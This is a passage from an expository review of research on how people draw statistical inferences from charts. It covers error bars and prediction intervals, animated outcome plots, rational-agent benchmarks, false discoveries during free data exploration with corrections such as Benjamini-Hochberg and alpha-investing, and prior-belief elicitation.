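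These ratios appear to compare the average answers of the participants and the agents, because they match the average errors implied by the table much better than they match the size of individual errors. A single viewer's error also depends on how widely individual answers spread. If the overall figures for the spread and the effect of deviation applied everywhere, a typical participant would have a smaller error than the flat-prior agent only beyond a deviation of about 0.5, and a smaller error than the agent with the participant's own prior only beyond about 0.8. Koonchanok and colleagues likewise caution that individual answers may be further from the truth even if people collectively resist extreme samples. An organisation that averages the judgments of 50 analysts might gain from this resistance, but one that relies on a single analyst usually would not.

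Their second experiment tested whether people rely more on common knowledge when the data are less dependable. Its 148 participants each judged 24 scatterplots. The researchers halved the uncertainty of the slope for half of the plots and doubled it for the rest. They expected the agents' lead over participants to shrink when uncertainty was high, but it barely changed. The agent with the participant's prior was 2.0 times as close to the truth as participants at low uncertainty and 1.9 times at high uncertainty.

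Extreme samples misled participants less on topics where the crowd workers had agreed with one another. On those topics, the effect of deviation fell by about the same amount at both levels of uncertainty, from 18.1 to 10.0 at the low level and from 23.8 to 15.5 at the high one. A statistical comparison strongly favoured a model in which agreement and uncertainty acted separately. Participants therefore did not rely more on their intuition when uncertainty was higher.

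### Whether intuition helped

Koonchanok and colleagues suggest that people use their knowledge to recognise and discount misleading samples. A simpler explanation is that they discount every sample. A viewer's revised belief can be written as a weighted average:

estimate = w × data + (1 − w) × prior

If the true correlation and a viewer's prior are both 0 and a sample happens to show 0.4, an agent with a flat prior gives the sample a weight (w) of 1 and answers 0.40. An agent with the viewer's prior uses a w of 0.60 and answers 0.24, while the viewer uses a w of 0.46 and answers 0.18. Someone with the same prior who never saw the sample would answer 0, which is correct. When the prior is right, any reduction in w reduces the error, especially for extreme samples.

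If the true correlation is instead 0.4, with the same prior of 0 and a sample that correctly shows 0.4, giving more weight to the prior now increases the error. The flat-prior agent makes no error, the agent with the viewer's prior is off by 0.16, the viewer is off by 0.22, and the person who never looked at the sample is off by 0.40.

Which effect dominates depends on the typical sizes of the two errors. If s is the typical error of the sample, b is the typical error of the prior, and the two are independent and average zero, then

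mean squared error = w² × s² + (1 − w)² × b²

Giving the sample a weight of 0.46 produces a smaller error than giving it 0.60 as long as b, the typical error of the prior, is less than about 1.06 times s, the typical error of the sample. The deviations in the first experiment suggest that s is about 0.25, so the lower weight gives a smaller error if priors are typically wrong by less than about 0.27. Among samples that miss the true value by 0.4, this limit rises to about 0.42. Looking only at extreme samples therefore favours viewers who give the data less weight, even if their priors are rather poor, because it selects cases in which the data are misleading.

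Participants were likely to have accurate priors, because the "true" relationships were the average beliefs of crowd workers much like them. One question was about the lengths of people's first and last names, with a true slope of 0.03, so anyone who answered "no relation" before and after seeing the sample would get an almost perfect score. Koonchanok and colleagues took a cluster of answers with no error as a sign that many participants corrected for extreme samples, but people who left their sliders where they were would produce the same cluster.

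Participants did worse on topics where the crowd workers had disagreed. Their average error went from about zero to −2.8 points, while the flat-prior agent's hardly changed. Even these topics did not test widespread false beliefs, because the average belief still served as the correct answer.

The participants gave larger samples more weight, so they were not simply sticking to their earlier beliefs. But they could have done this by following a general rule about sample size, so it does not show that they could tell a misleading sample of 15 points from a representative one.

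### An experiment to separate judgement from inertia

Researchers could run a first check on the existing data by adding the benchmark that Karduni and colleagues used, an agent that keeps the participant's prior whatever the sample shows. If this agent did even better than participants on extreme samples, researchers would not need intuition to explain the participants' resistance. The participants also rated how reliable each sample seemed. If they were exercising judgement, they should have rated misleading samples as less reliable than faithful ones of the same size that were equally far from their priors.

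A stronger test needs true relationships that do not come from anyone's opinion. Researchers could use correlations established by large, well-conducted surveys, including some that most people get wrong. They would then set up some trials in which the prior is right and the sample is misleading, and others in which the prior is wrong and the sample is accurate. Both kinds of trial would have the same distance between prior and sample, number of points, and stated confidence.

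Suppose the prior is 0 and the sample shows 0.6. A viewer who always gives the sample a weight of 0.46 would answer about 0.28, whether the sample is misleading or her prior is wrong. A viewer with good judgement would answer closer to 0 in the first case and closer to 0.6 in the second. She might know something about the subject that her slider settings did not capture, or notice that the trend depends on two odd points. The difference between her average answers in the two cases would measure her judgement, and the overall weight she gives the data would measure her conservatism.

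Two controls would help identify why people resisted misleading samples. Moving the sliders to a random position before the second answer would show how much of the resistance came from people leaving the sliders where they were. Another group could see the same plots with the variables called A and B, after receiving the first group's priors as a summary of earlier research. If this group resisted misleading samples equally well, knowledge of the subject could not be the reason. If only the people who saw the real names could tell misleading samples from faithful ones, they would have an ability that neither Bayesian agent had.

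## How the form of a display changes the conclusion

The choice of chart does not affect a t-test, but it can change a viewer's answer. For example, larger bins led people to report more false jumps at policy thresholds. Fisher and colleagues asked students to pick out scatterplots that showed significant relationships. They warn that adding a trend line makes viewers more likely to call a relationship significant, whatever its p-value. The line adds no data, so this is a change in response bias.

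The largest differences between displays arise from how they show variation. Some leave it out, and others show one kind that viewers mistake for another.

### Means and individual points

Suppose adults who exercise sleep 7.2 hours on average, those who don't sleep 6.9 hours, and the standard deviation in both groups is 1.2 hours. A bar chart of the two means looks the same whether each group contains 25 people or 500, but a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.38 with 25 people per group and less than 0.001 with 500. The test uses the spread and the number of people in each group. The bars show neither, so no viewer could work out the p-value from them, whereas a plot with one dot per person shows both.

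Hullman and Gelman warn that software that aggregates data by default can cause analysts to overlook variation and draw conclusions the data do not support. Nguyen, Qiao and colleagues report in *Exploring the Effects of Aggregation Choices on Untrained Visualization Users’ Generalizations* (2020) that Tableau, a commercial program, sums values by default, so plotting two numerical variables produces a scatterplot with a single point. Voyager, a research system, plots every record instead.

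Nguyen and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 online workers each, most of whom had little statistical training. Each person saw 15 charts about the customers of an invented online shop. Some charts showed only means, some showed a mark for every customer, and some showed both. Participants wrote down any conclusions about the whole customer population that they would be willing to report to a manager, and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100. The sample contained 1,000 customers in the first experiment and 50 in the second. The researchers had simulated the customers from a known model, so they could check whether each conclusion was true.

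| | 1,000 records, means only | 1,000 records, individual marks | 50 records, means only | 50 records, individual marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 528 | 607 | 500 | 550 |
| Accurate | 67.2% | 65.5% | 49.8% | 49.5% |
| Mentioned an effect without its size | 37.9% | 29.7% | 55.2% | 37.9% |

Individual marks made no reliable difference to accuracy, but people who saw them were less likely to write that an effect was simply present or absent. In the raw counts, the share of such statements fell by about a fifth with the large sample (1,000 records) and a third with the small one (50 records). Nguyen and colleagues describe the statements as 0.43 times as likely with the large sample and 0.17 times as likely with the small one, but these figures are odds ratios, adjusted for differences between people and between datasets, and they make the change sound larger than it was. People who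 saw individual marks were also less confident, by 3.6 points out of 100 with the large sample and 5.9 with the small one.

It is less clear that individual marks helped people take account of sample size. Viewers of individual marks wrote 9% fewer statements about the small sample than about the large one, compared with 5% fewer among viewers of means, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy across all displays fell from 66% to 52% with the small sample. Yet participants rated their confidence at 90 or higher for 32% of their statements about the small sample, compared with 25% for the large one. The second group had less training in statistics, which may explain part of this. People rarely wrote about variation even when the display showed it. Only three of the 1,743 statements in the first experiment concerned variance.

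### Two kinds of error bar

An error bar adds variation to a chart of means, but the same mark can stand for two very different quantities. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much individual outcomes vary. The standard error measures how precisely the researcher knows the mean, and for a sample of n it is

standard error = σ / √n

More data shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same. Error bars that extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean show a 95% confidence interval for the mean, while bars that extend 1.96 standard deviations show a 95% prediction interval, which should contain about 95% of individual outcomes if they are normally distributed. A review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012 found that 49% of error bars showed standard errors and 42% showed standard deviations.

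Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested how the choice between confidence intervals and prediction intervals affects lay readers. They told 2,351 online workers about a contest to slide a boulder as far as possible across ice for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". A standard boulder slides 100 metres on average, and a special one, which the contestant can rent, slides 104. Both have a standard deviation of 15.3 metres. They simulated 1,000 slides of each boulder and plotted the means with one of the two kinds of interval. The confidence intervals extended about 1 metre either side of the mean, on an axis from 99 to 105 metres, and the prediction intervals extended 30 metres, on an axis from 70 to 130.

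If each boulder slides once, the difference in distance has a mean of 4 metres and a standard deviation of √2 × 15.3, or 21.6, so the special boulder wins 57% of the time. Readers who saw prediction intervals put its chance of winning at 67% on average and were willing to pay 50 Ice Dollars to rent it. Those who saw confidence intervals put the chance at 86% and were willing to pay 80. The rental raises the chance of winning a 250-dollar prize by seven percentage points, so it is worth only 17.5 to someone who maximises expected winnings. When the caption described both kinds of interval, the average offers were closer, at 54 and 72.

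Someone who mistook the confidence intervals for the range of individual slides would conclude that the special boulder wins almost every time. Many readers seem to have made this mistake. In a second experiment, the most common answer among those who saw confidence intervals was close to 100%.

That experiment also tested whether the narrow axis caused the error, by drawing the confidence intervals on the wide axis of the other chart. The average offer fell from 88 to 70, still well above the 52 for prediction intervals, and estimates of the chance of winning barely improved, so the narrow axis explains only part of the error. When readers drew the distribution of slides they expected, those who had seen confidence intervals on either axis got the means about right but made the spread too small, with an average standard deviation of about 11 metres for the original pair of boulders.

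Prediction intervals also had limits. For half of the participants, Hofman and colleagues replaced the special boulder with a better one that wins 76% of the time. The true chance of winning was 19 percentage points higher with the better boulder, but average estimates were only 10 points higher with prediction intervals and 3 points higher with confidence intervals. Readers of prediction intervals were about right for the better boulder and too optimistic about the weaker one, so their accuracy depended partly on which boulder they judged.

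Confidence intervals still suit some questions, such as whether two means differ. A t-test on the 1,000 slides of each boulder gives a t of about 5.8, so the special boulder is almost certainly better on average. The chart with confidence intervals makes that easy to see. On the chart with prediction intervals, the two bars overlap almost completely, and a viewer would have to divide their length by √1,000, or about 32, to reach the same conclusion. Hofman and colleagues asked only about individual outcomes. An experiment that also asked whether the means differ might well find that prediction intervals lead people to miss real differences.

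Confidence intervals can also mislead readers, many of whom conclude that two means do not differ significantly if their intervals overlap. With equal standard errors, two 95% intervals just touch when the means are 3.92 standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one mean, so t is 2.77 and the p-value is about 0.006. A reader who requires a gap between the intervals is therefore using a threshold about nine times as strict as 0.05, and will miss differences that are significant at the 0.05 level in a t-test.

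Professional training does not prevent people from confusing the uncertainty of an estimate with the variation in outcomes. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants who saw only the uncertainty of the estimate could substantially overestimate treatment effects, while those who also saw the variation in outcomes judged the results more accurately.

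Giving the same information in words seems to help less. In *Not a panacea*, medical students read abstracts with or without standard deviations and Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. These additions did not systematically reduce misconceptions. For one topic, at least 61% of students inferred clinical relevance directly from statistical significance. Cohen's d did help with that abstract, which reported a very small effect in a large sample, but the abstract also contained an inconsistency that may have confused some students.

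### Animated outcomes

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one random draw from the distribution, such as one slide of each boulder. A viewer can judge the chance of winning from how often the special boulder is ahead. Hofman and colleagues tested one in their second experiment at 400 milliseconds a frame, the same speed Kim and colleagues used. It did about as well as prediction intervals, with an average offer of 49 Ice Dollars for the weaker boulder.

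Animation adds sampling error because viewers see only the frames shown while they watch. In ten seconds, a viewer sees 25 frames. If the true chance of winning is 57%, the share of wins among those frames has a standard error of about ten percentage points. After a minute, or 150 frames, it is still four points. The full animation lasted more than six minutes, and few people would watch all of it.

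*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) tested animation on a task closer to statistical inference. Participants saw a bar chart of the jobs added to an economy in each month of a year and had to decide which of two trends had produced it. The expected number stayed at 150,000 a month in one trend and rose from 150,000 in January to 350,000 in December in the other. Monthly figures varied around both trends with a standard deviation of 95,000. Two reference displays beside the chart, one per trend, showed the expected variation either with error bars or by animating simulated years. Each simulated year stayed on screen for 1.5 seconds, much longer than the frames in the boulder experiment.

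The researchers measured the strength of the evidence in each chart by how much better one trend explained it than the other:

evidence = |log₁₀(P(data | no growth) / P(data | growth))|

An evidence of 1 means that one trend makes the data ten times as probable as the other. A formal procedure that calculates this ratio is always right on the task, because the researchers counted the more probable trend as the correct answer. For each of 50 participants, they estimated the evidence needed to be right about 75% of the time. This threshold was 0.68 lower with animation than with error bars (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.19). Since 10^0.68 is about 4.8, participants using the animation needed a ratio about a fifth as large to reach the same accuracy.

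This finding bears on Hullman and Gelman's question of whether animated replicates would help analysts take uncertainty into account. Participants became more sensitive to the evidence, which a change in response bias alone would not explain. The task also resembles a model check in which software supplies the simulated data. But participants knew that one of two stated trends was correct. An analyst exploring new data usually isn't given the possible trends in advance, so may not get the same benefit.

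Unlike error bars, animated simulations move and show whole simulated years instead of summaries. To separate the effects of these two differences, Kale and colleagues ran a second experiment comparing animated lines with a static plot of many simulated lines. Viewers again needed less evidence with the animation, so the movement itself seems to have helped.

### Distance as a shortcut

Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, studied how viewers use graphs to make judgments and decisions. Participants compared a fantasy sports team's predicted scores with and without a new player. They estimated the probability that the team would score higher with the player, and decided whether to pay for the player. The predictions appeared as intervals, density curves, animated outcomes or quantile dotplots, in which each dot stands for an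 equal share of the probability. Each display had versions with and without marks for the means.

Adding the means biased answers slightly but reliably, which is consistent with viewers judging the effect by the distance between the two distributions. This shortcut fails when the spread changes. If the player raises the average score by 5 points, the team scores higher with the player 76% of the time when the standard deviation is 5, but 59% of the time when it is 15, as it was in half of the trials. On a fixed axis, the distance is the same in both cases. Leaving out the means cannot prevent the shortcut, because viewers can also estimate the distance between two curves that have no marked centre.

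Kale, Kay and Hullman also found that many people switched strategies during the experiment and that many did not use the best strategy a display allowed. The average score for a display therefore combines scores from people who read it differently. The designs that led to the least biased estimates did not always lead to the best decisions, so it is hard to say which display is better.

### The rational-agent benchmark

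A viewer can score poorly because the display left out information she needed, because she failed to extract it, or because she used it badly. To separate these causes, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) calculate how well a rational agent would do in the same experiment in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*. Unlike the agents of Koonchanok and colleagues, this agent is given the process the researchers used to generate the data and takes its prior from that.

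In Wu and colleagues' example, participants see a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decide whether to salt a car park. They lose 100 points if they don't salt and it freezes, and 10 points if they salt and it doesn't freeze. The temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 5°C and a standard deviation that is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5°C.

| Standard deviation | Chance of freezing | Expected score without salt | Expected score with salt |
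|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62% | −0.62 | −9.94 |
| 3 | 4.78% | −4.78 | −9.52 |
| 4 | 10.56% | −10.56 | −8.94 |
| 5 | 15.87% | −15.87 | −8.41 |

Salting is the better choice when the chance of freezing is above 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. (Wu and colleagues use a threshold of 10%, which does not affect the results.) An agent that never sees the forecast knows only the average chance, 7.96%, so it never salts and scores −7.96, the baseline. An agent that sees the standard deviation salts on the two riskier kinds of night and scores −5.69 on average, the benchmark. The difference, 2.27 points, is the value of the information.

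A display that shows only the mean shows 5°C every night. It loses all the value of the information, because even a perfect viewer can't use it to score above the baseline. An interval, a shaded gradient or an animation shows the standard deviation and loses none of that value, at least for an agent that reads it perfectly.

Wu and colleagues then divide the losses that come from the viewer. They calculate a calibrated score, which is what a rational agent would earn if it saw only the viewer's answers and knew how often it froze after each one. The two losses are

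belief loss = (benchmark − calibrated score) / value of information

optimisation loss = (calibrated score − viewer's score) / value of information

Suppose Carla sees the intervals but estimates the chance of freezing at 5% every night, while Dev estimates it at exactly half its true value. Neither estimates more than 9.1% on any night, so neither salts, and both score −7.96. Carla's answers contain no information about the weather, so her belief loss is 100%. Dev's four different answers identify the four kinds of night perfectly. An agent that knew to double them would reach the benchmark, so his belief loss is zero and his optimisation loss is 100%. A clearer display might help Carla, but Dev needs to learn what his probabilities mean. The researchers could not have distinguished Carla from Dev if they had recorded only the decisions to salt.

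The same calculation can reveal a badly designed experiment before anyone takes part. If participants earn $1 a night plus one cent per point, an agent that ignores the forecast earns 92.0 cents on average and one that reads it perfectly earns 94.3 cents. Participants would have little financial reason to look at the display, so a small difference between displays might reflect their lack of effort.

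Wu and colleagues applied the method to the fantasy sports experiment. All the displays gave a rational agent the same information, so differences in participants' results did not come from missing data. Participants' hiring decisions scored above the baseline and fairly close to the benchmark. Their probability estimates would have led to worse decisions, but improved considerably after calibration. So people had extracted much of the information but had trouble expressing it as a probability.

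Kale, Kay and Hullman suggested that people may perceive probabilities one way but weigh them another way when deciding, or that not paying participants for their estimates made a difference. Wu and colleagues offer the simpler possibility that the probability participants were asked to estimate was harder to read from the displays than the chance of winning, which the decision depended on. Asking participants directly about the chance of winning would test this.

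Belief loss on the probability estimates was smallest with quantile dotplots and largest with animated outcomes, perhaps because people stopped watching the animation too soon. By contrast, animation had favourable results in the jobs experiment, where it was compared with error bars and static lines and viewers only had to choose between two trends.

The benchmark also clarifies the boulder results. An agent that knows the sample size can convert confidence intervals into prediction intervals, so both charts give it the same information. The larger overestimates with confidence intervals therefore came from how people read them. But the method cannot score the first boulder experiment, because everyone saw the same data, and an agent that knew the design would know the answer without looking at the chart.

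This knowledge of the design can make a display seem more informative than it would be in real use. Wu and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which people used predicted bus arrival times to decide when to leave for the stop. One display showed only a single predicted time, but by the benchmark it lost no information, because each distribution of arrival times in the experiment had a different mean. The agent could recognise the distribution from its mean and work out the uncertainty, which no passenger could do. A more realistic benchmark would give the agent only what a regular passenger might know about how late buses run, and the single predicted time would then probably lose some of the information's value.

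## False discoveries when people explore data freely

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher chose the chart and asked one question about it. An analyst with a new dataset makes her own charts, often dozens, and reports whatever catches her eye. The more charts she looks at, the more likely she is to find a striking pattern that arose by chance.

Zgraggen (2018), in *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, gives the example of Jean, who works for a charity and wants to know whether its thank-you gifts persuade new donors to give again, as about half usually do. Zgraggen generated the last ten years of donor data at random, so the gifts had no effect. Jean looks at one chart for each year. Nine look ordinary, but in 2016, when the charity sent out USB drives, noticeably more donors came back, and a test on that year alone gives a p-value of 0.028.

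If no real effects exist and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in m tests at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95^m

The chance of at least one false positive is 40% for Jean's ten years and 64% for 20 tests. Tests on the same dataset are often related, which changes the 64%, but on average one of the 20 will still be a false positive.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.0025, and the chance of any false positive is then at most 5%. The stricter threshold greatly reduces power. With 30 adults and a true correlation of 0.40 between exercise and sleep, power falls from about 60% to about 20%.

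The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the discoveries. The analyst sorts her m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k as discoveries. For Jean's ten years, the procedure raises the p-value for 2016 to about 0.3.

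Both corrections require the number of comparisons, which is hard to determine when someone has been looking at charts. Jean may have compared each year with the usual 50%, which makes 10 comparisons, or every year with every other, which makes 45. He would probably mention only 2016 to his colleagues, although he would have reported any other year that looked equally odd. Software can record which charts he opened, but not what he was looking for in them.

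### Conclusions from 28 analysts

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often free exploration leads to false conclusions. They recruited 28 students who had taken introductory statistics and had some experience with data analysis tools. Each student had up to 15 minutes to explore a dataset of 300 or 1,000 records about either an online shop's customers or people's sleep. The researchers asked the students for "any reliable observations" about the wider population.

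The researchers had generated a separate dataset for each student. They paired the variables at random and gave each pair a random correlation, while variables from different pairs were independent. If a student wrote that age was related to purchase amount, the researchers could look up whether it was. They mostly checked more complicated statements, such as one about the average age of a subgroup, against a sample of 100 million records generated by the same process.

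The students reported 155 conclusions. Converting the published averages back into counts gives 119 positive claims, such as that two variables were correlated, and 36 negative claims. Of these, 91 positive claims and one negative claim were false, so 59% of the conclusions were wrong. The published figure of over 60% comes from averaging the students' individual error rates, which gives 62.5%.

Most possible claims about these datasets were false. The sleep data had ten variables, which form 45 pairs, and only five of those pairs were related. A student who picked pairs at random and declared them related would have been wrong 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the students' actual positive claims. Formally testing all 45 pairs at the 5% level, without correcting for multiple comparisons, would produce about two false positives and up to five true ones, so about 30% of the discoveries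 would be false. The comparison is rough because many of the students' claims concerned averages or subgroups, but it suggests that the students did much worse than uncorrected tests.

The random pairing also made the students' knowledge of the world useless. One of them concluded that people who fall asleep faster sleep better, and spent the rest of her session looking for what affects how quickly people fall asleep. Her conclusion was false in her dataset, but reasonable to expect of real sleepers. The error rate might be lower among analysts who know their subject and work with real data.

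The 60% error rate might also be lower if people were penalized for mistakes. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and insights*, gave viewers incentives to be cautious. The viewers still controlled false discoveries less well than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but with some displays of uncertainty they did better than an analyst who made no correction. Sarma and colleagues also contrast the 60% rate with a rate of only about 20% in another study.

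### The comparisons that nobody reported

After each session, the student and an experimenter watched a recording of it with the student's eye movements drawn on top. The experimenter paused at every interaction and asked what the student had been comparing. The researchers identified 620 comparisons that students had made but not reported, about 22 per person.

Zgraggen and colleagues scored only what the students wrote down, so these unreported comparisons did not affect the estimate that over 60% of the conclusions were false, although Hullman and Gelman describe them as part of it. The unreported comparisons mattered in the next step, when the researchers turned every conclusion into a permutation or bootstrap test and corrected the results with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

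| How the conclusions were checked | Average false discovery rate |
|---|---|
| Students' judgement only | 73.8% |
| Tests on the same data, corrected for reported conclusions | 11.0% |
| Tests on the same data, corrected for reported and unreported comparisons | 6.2% |
| Tests on new data | 4.6% |

The average student's reported conclusions amounted to between five and six tests, so a lone small p-value had to be below about 0.009 to count as significant. Including her 22 unreported comparisons lowered that threshold to about 0.0018.

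The rates varied so much between students that the 11.0% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the evidence that counting unreported comparisons helps is weaker than it appears in the table. But simply testing the conclusions lowered the rate from 73.8% to 11.0%, which is far too large a fall to be due to chance.

Testing on new data gave the lowest rate of false discoveries, but analysts often can't get new data. They can instead explore one half of the data they have and test on the other, though this reduces power. If the analyst of the 30 adults kept 15 of them for the test, her chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40 would fall from about 60% to about 33%.

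### Software that counts comparisons

Few analysts will agree to an eye-tracking interview, so the same group of researchers proposed that software do the counting. Counting matters more when software also suggests charts. In *Towards Sustainable Insights*, Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues report that people in their own online survey who go to saunas were more likely to know that Mike Stonebraker, a database researcher, is not a character in *The Simpsons*. A program that searches enough pairs of questions will find many such chance results.

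Zhao, Zgraggen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Visual Data Exploration*, presented a system that works out hypotheses from the charts an analyst makes and controls false discoveries as she goes. Garg and Wang (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*, a set of course slides, list the rules for deciding which charts count:

- A chart of the whole dataset is not a hypothesis unless the analyst says it is.
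- A chart with a filter is a test of whether the filter makes a difference. If the analyst plots belief in aliens only for people who watch films on DVD, the software compares them with everyone in the dataset.
- Two charts side by side with opposite filters, such as people who earn more than $50,000 and people who don't, are a test of whether the two groups differ. This test replaces the earlier comparison with the whole dataset.

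The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not suit this setting because it needs all the p-values at once, so a chart the analyst opens later could overturn an earlier discovery. The researchers instead used alpha-investing, a method by the statisticians Dean Foster and Robert Stine that makes each decision final. The analyst starts with a budget, which is 0.0475 in a common version. A test at threshold a subtracts a/(1 − a) from the budget if the result is not significant and adds 0.05 if it is. After four non-significant results at a threshold of 0.01, she has about 0.007 left, so her next test must use a threshold of about 0.007 or less. The order of her tests matters because an analyst who begins with unpromising charts may have little budget left for a good one.

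In Zgraggen's version of the interface, a gauge at the side of the screen shows the remaining budget, and a list below it shows the hypotheses tested so far. If a result is not significant, the software also estimates how much more data would make it significant if the effect stayed the same size.

The weak point is that the software has to guess which hypothesis the analyst had in mind. An analyst who filters a chart may be comparing averages, spreads or whole distributions, and each comparison calls for a different test. Zgraggen trained a simple classifier to identify which of five kinds of hypothesis a student was considering, based on what the student said aloud while reporting a conclusion, and it was right 68% of the time. Software that relied only on mouse clicks would probably do worse, so he wanted users to be able to correct it.

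### One look and many tests

Hullman and Gelman object that this work treats each graphical comparison as one statistical test, although a single scatterplot supports many judgements. They also point out that a null hypothesis of exactly zero difference is often implausible from the start.

The first objection is a serious problem for automatic counting. If an analyst would have reported any of four features of a filtered chart, the software counts one test when she has made four, and the stated limit on false discoveries no longer holds. If she applied the filter only to look for typing errors, the software counts a test she never made. It does not count an unfiltered histogram as a test, although she may draw a conclusion from it. *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) treats multiple comparisons within one view separately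 from those between views, a distinction these rules do not make.

The objection also applies to the corrected rate of 6.2%, because that rate depends on how the researchers translated each glance into a test. It doesn't apply to the figure of over 60%, which comes from checking written claims against a known process and would be the same if nobody had counted any comparisons.

The objection does affect the explanation for that figure. The students made 775 comparisons, reported and unreported. If each had been a single test at the 5% level, the expected number of false claims would have been at most about 39, even if none of the variables had been related. They made 91. Either they accepted much weaker evidence than a significance test requires, or each comparison offered more than one way to mistake chance for a real pattern. If a student could respond to two or three independent features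 in each comparison, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the expected number of false claims would be between 76 and 111.

Zgraggen and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, because they did not vary how many charts people saw or how many features each chart offered. Their experiment shows that free exploration produced many false conclusions, but it gives much weaker evidence that the number of comparisons was the cause. Hullman and Gelman consider the possibility that people report only patterns so large that no test is needed, but think it less likely, and the students in this experiment did not limit themselves to such patterns.

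The second objection limits how far the 60% applies to real data. Most of the variables in the students' data were exactly unrelated, but in a real survey nearly every variable is slightly related to every other. A claim that two variables are related would therefore seldom be strictly false, and analysts would mostly be wrong about the direction or size of the relationship.

### Stating expectations first

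Another approach is to have analysts say what they expect before they see the data. Koonchanok, Baser and colleagues (2021), in *Data Prophecy*, built PredictMe, a tool in which users draw the pattern they expect and then compare it with the data. People who stated their beliefs first were more deliberate, but they inspected fewer charts and made fewer discoveries. It remained unclear whether their conclusions were more reliable.

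Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, tested how reliably people draw conclusions from scatterplots. Eighty online workers each answered 16 questions, such as how phone use relates to sleep. Half first set a trend line to show the relationship they expected and a slider to show how sure they were. Everyone then saw a scatterplot, adjusted the line and slider to what they now believed, and described the true relationship in their own words. Most of the plots had only nine points, and six of the 16 were misleading, with slopes far from the true ones.

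The people who had stated their expectations were right 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the others. Their false discovery rate was about 12% lower. In a second experiment, Koonchanok and colleagues also highlighted the uncertainty of the sample and evidence against people's beliefs, but neither improved the results significantly.

These gains are modest. Half of the true relationships were zero, so someone who answered "no relationship" every time would have been right 50% of the time, more often than the people who had not stated their expectations. Also, only the people who had made a prediction saw it beside the sample, so the display may account for part of the benefit.

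The design also favoured prior beliefs, because the true relationships matched the average opinions of online workers, as in the later experiments on people's resistance to extreme samples. The design did not include common beliefs that were wrong. Hullman and Gelman think asking people for their prior beliefs could help or harm, depending on how much weight they then give those beliefs.

### The gorilla in the data

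In *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020), Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher looked for harm from having a hypothesis. They gave 33 students an invented dataset of the body mass index and daily steps of nearly 1,800 men and women. They asked 19 of the students to test three hypotheses, such as that men and women differed in average daily steps, and asked the other 14 only what they could conclude from the data. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a waving gorilla.

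Nine of the 14 students without a hypothesis found the gorilla, compared with five of the 19 who had hypotheses to test. The odds of finding it were about five times as high without a hypothesis (one-sided p = 0.034). The sample was so small that if one fewer of the 14 had found the gorilla, the p-value would have risen to about 0.08.

The experiment also doesn't show that students looked at the gorilla without seeing it, as people did in the well-known psychology experiment in which viewers who were counting basketball passes overlooked a person in a gorilla suit. A student can compare average steps or calculate a correlation without drawing a scatterplot. The hypotheses may have led students to skip the plot, which is a failure of exploration and not of perception. For an analyst the result is the same, and a tool that always drew the plot might prevent it. (Researchers have since tried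 hidden gorillas on AI systems as well.)

Teppo Felin and colleagues replied in *The data-hypothesis relationship* (2021) that observation always depends on a prior question or expectation, so nobody analyses data without some hypothesis. Yanai and Lercher answered in *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021) that they wanted exploration and hypotheses to inform each other. Felin and colleagues' point resembles Gelman's view that surprise requires an expectation, and it is a fair criticism of the phrase "hypothesis-free". But it does not account for the difference between the two groups, which received the same data with different instructions.

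A more practical limitation is that the experiment measured how often students missed a striking pattern in the dataset, not how often free exploration would have led them to report something false. Koonchanok and colleagues had the opposite limitation. They asked about one relationship at a time, so nobody could miss a pattern by failing to make the right chart.

### Fewer false positives and more misses

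Expectations affect both the evidence that a viewer demands and the places where she looks. The first effect follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of one explanation over another by how many times more probable the data are under the first than under the second. For example, a scatterplot might be four times as probable if two variables are related as if they are not. A viewer who had given a relationship a 50% chance should then be 80% sure of it, while one who had given it a 10% chance should be only 31% sure.

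If both report whatever they think more likely than not, the sceptic reports a relationship only when the data favour it by more than nine to one. She will report fewer accidental patterns, but she will also miss real ones with weaker evidence. Whether she makes fewer errors in total depends on how often her scepticism is justified. She will if she is sceptical about the right topics, but she might not if she is equally strict about everything.

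Beliefs can also change how strong a pattern looks. *Repeated Encoding Opportunities Mitigate Belief-Based Bias in Correlation Estimation* describes earlier findings that people's estimates of the correlation in a scatterplot are biased towards what they already believe. Where people looked predicted the size of this bias only in about the first 1.5 seconds of viewing. A viewer who expects no relationship may therefore see a weaker relationship than the plot shows, and also demand stronger evidence.

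The second effect is that the analyst searches less. If no effects are real, an analyst who tests three hypotheses has a 14% chance of at least one false positive, compared with 64% for one who makes 20 comparisons. Her risk is lower because she skips 17 comparisons, so she will miss any pattern they would have shown, however strong. A student who never plotted steps against body mass index would have missed any pattern in that plot, even with more data or a more lenient threshold.

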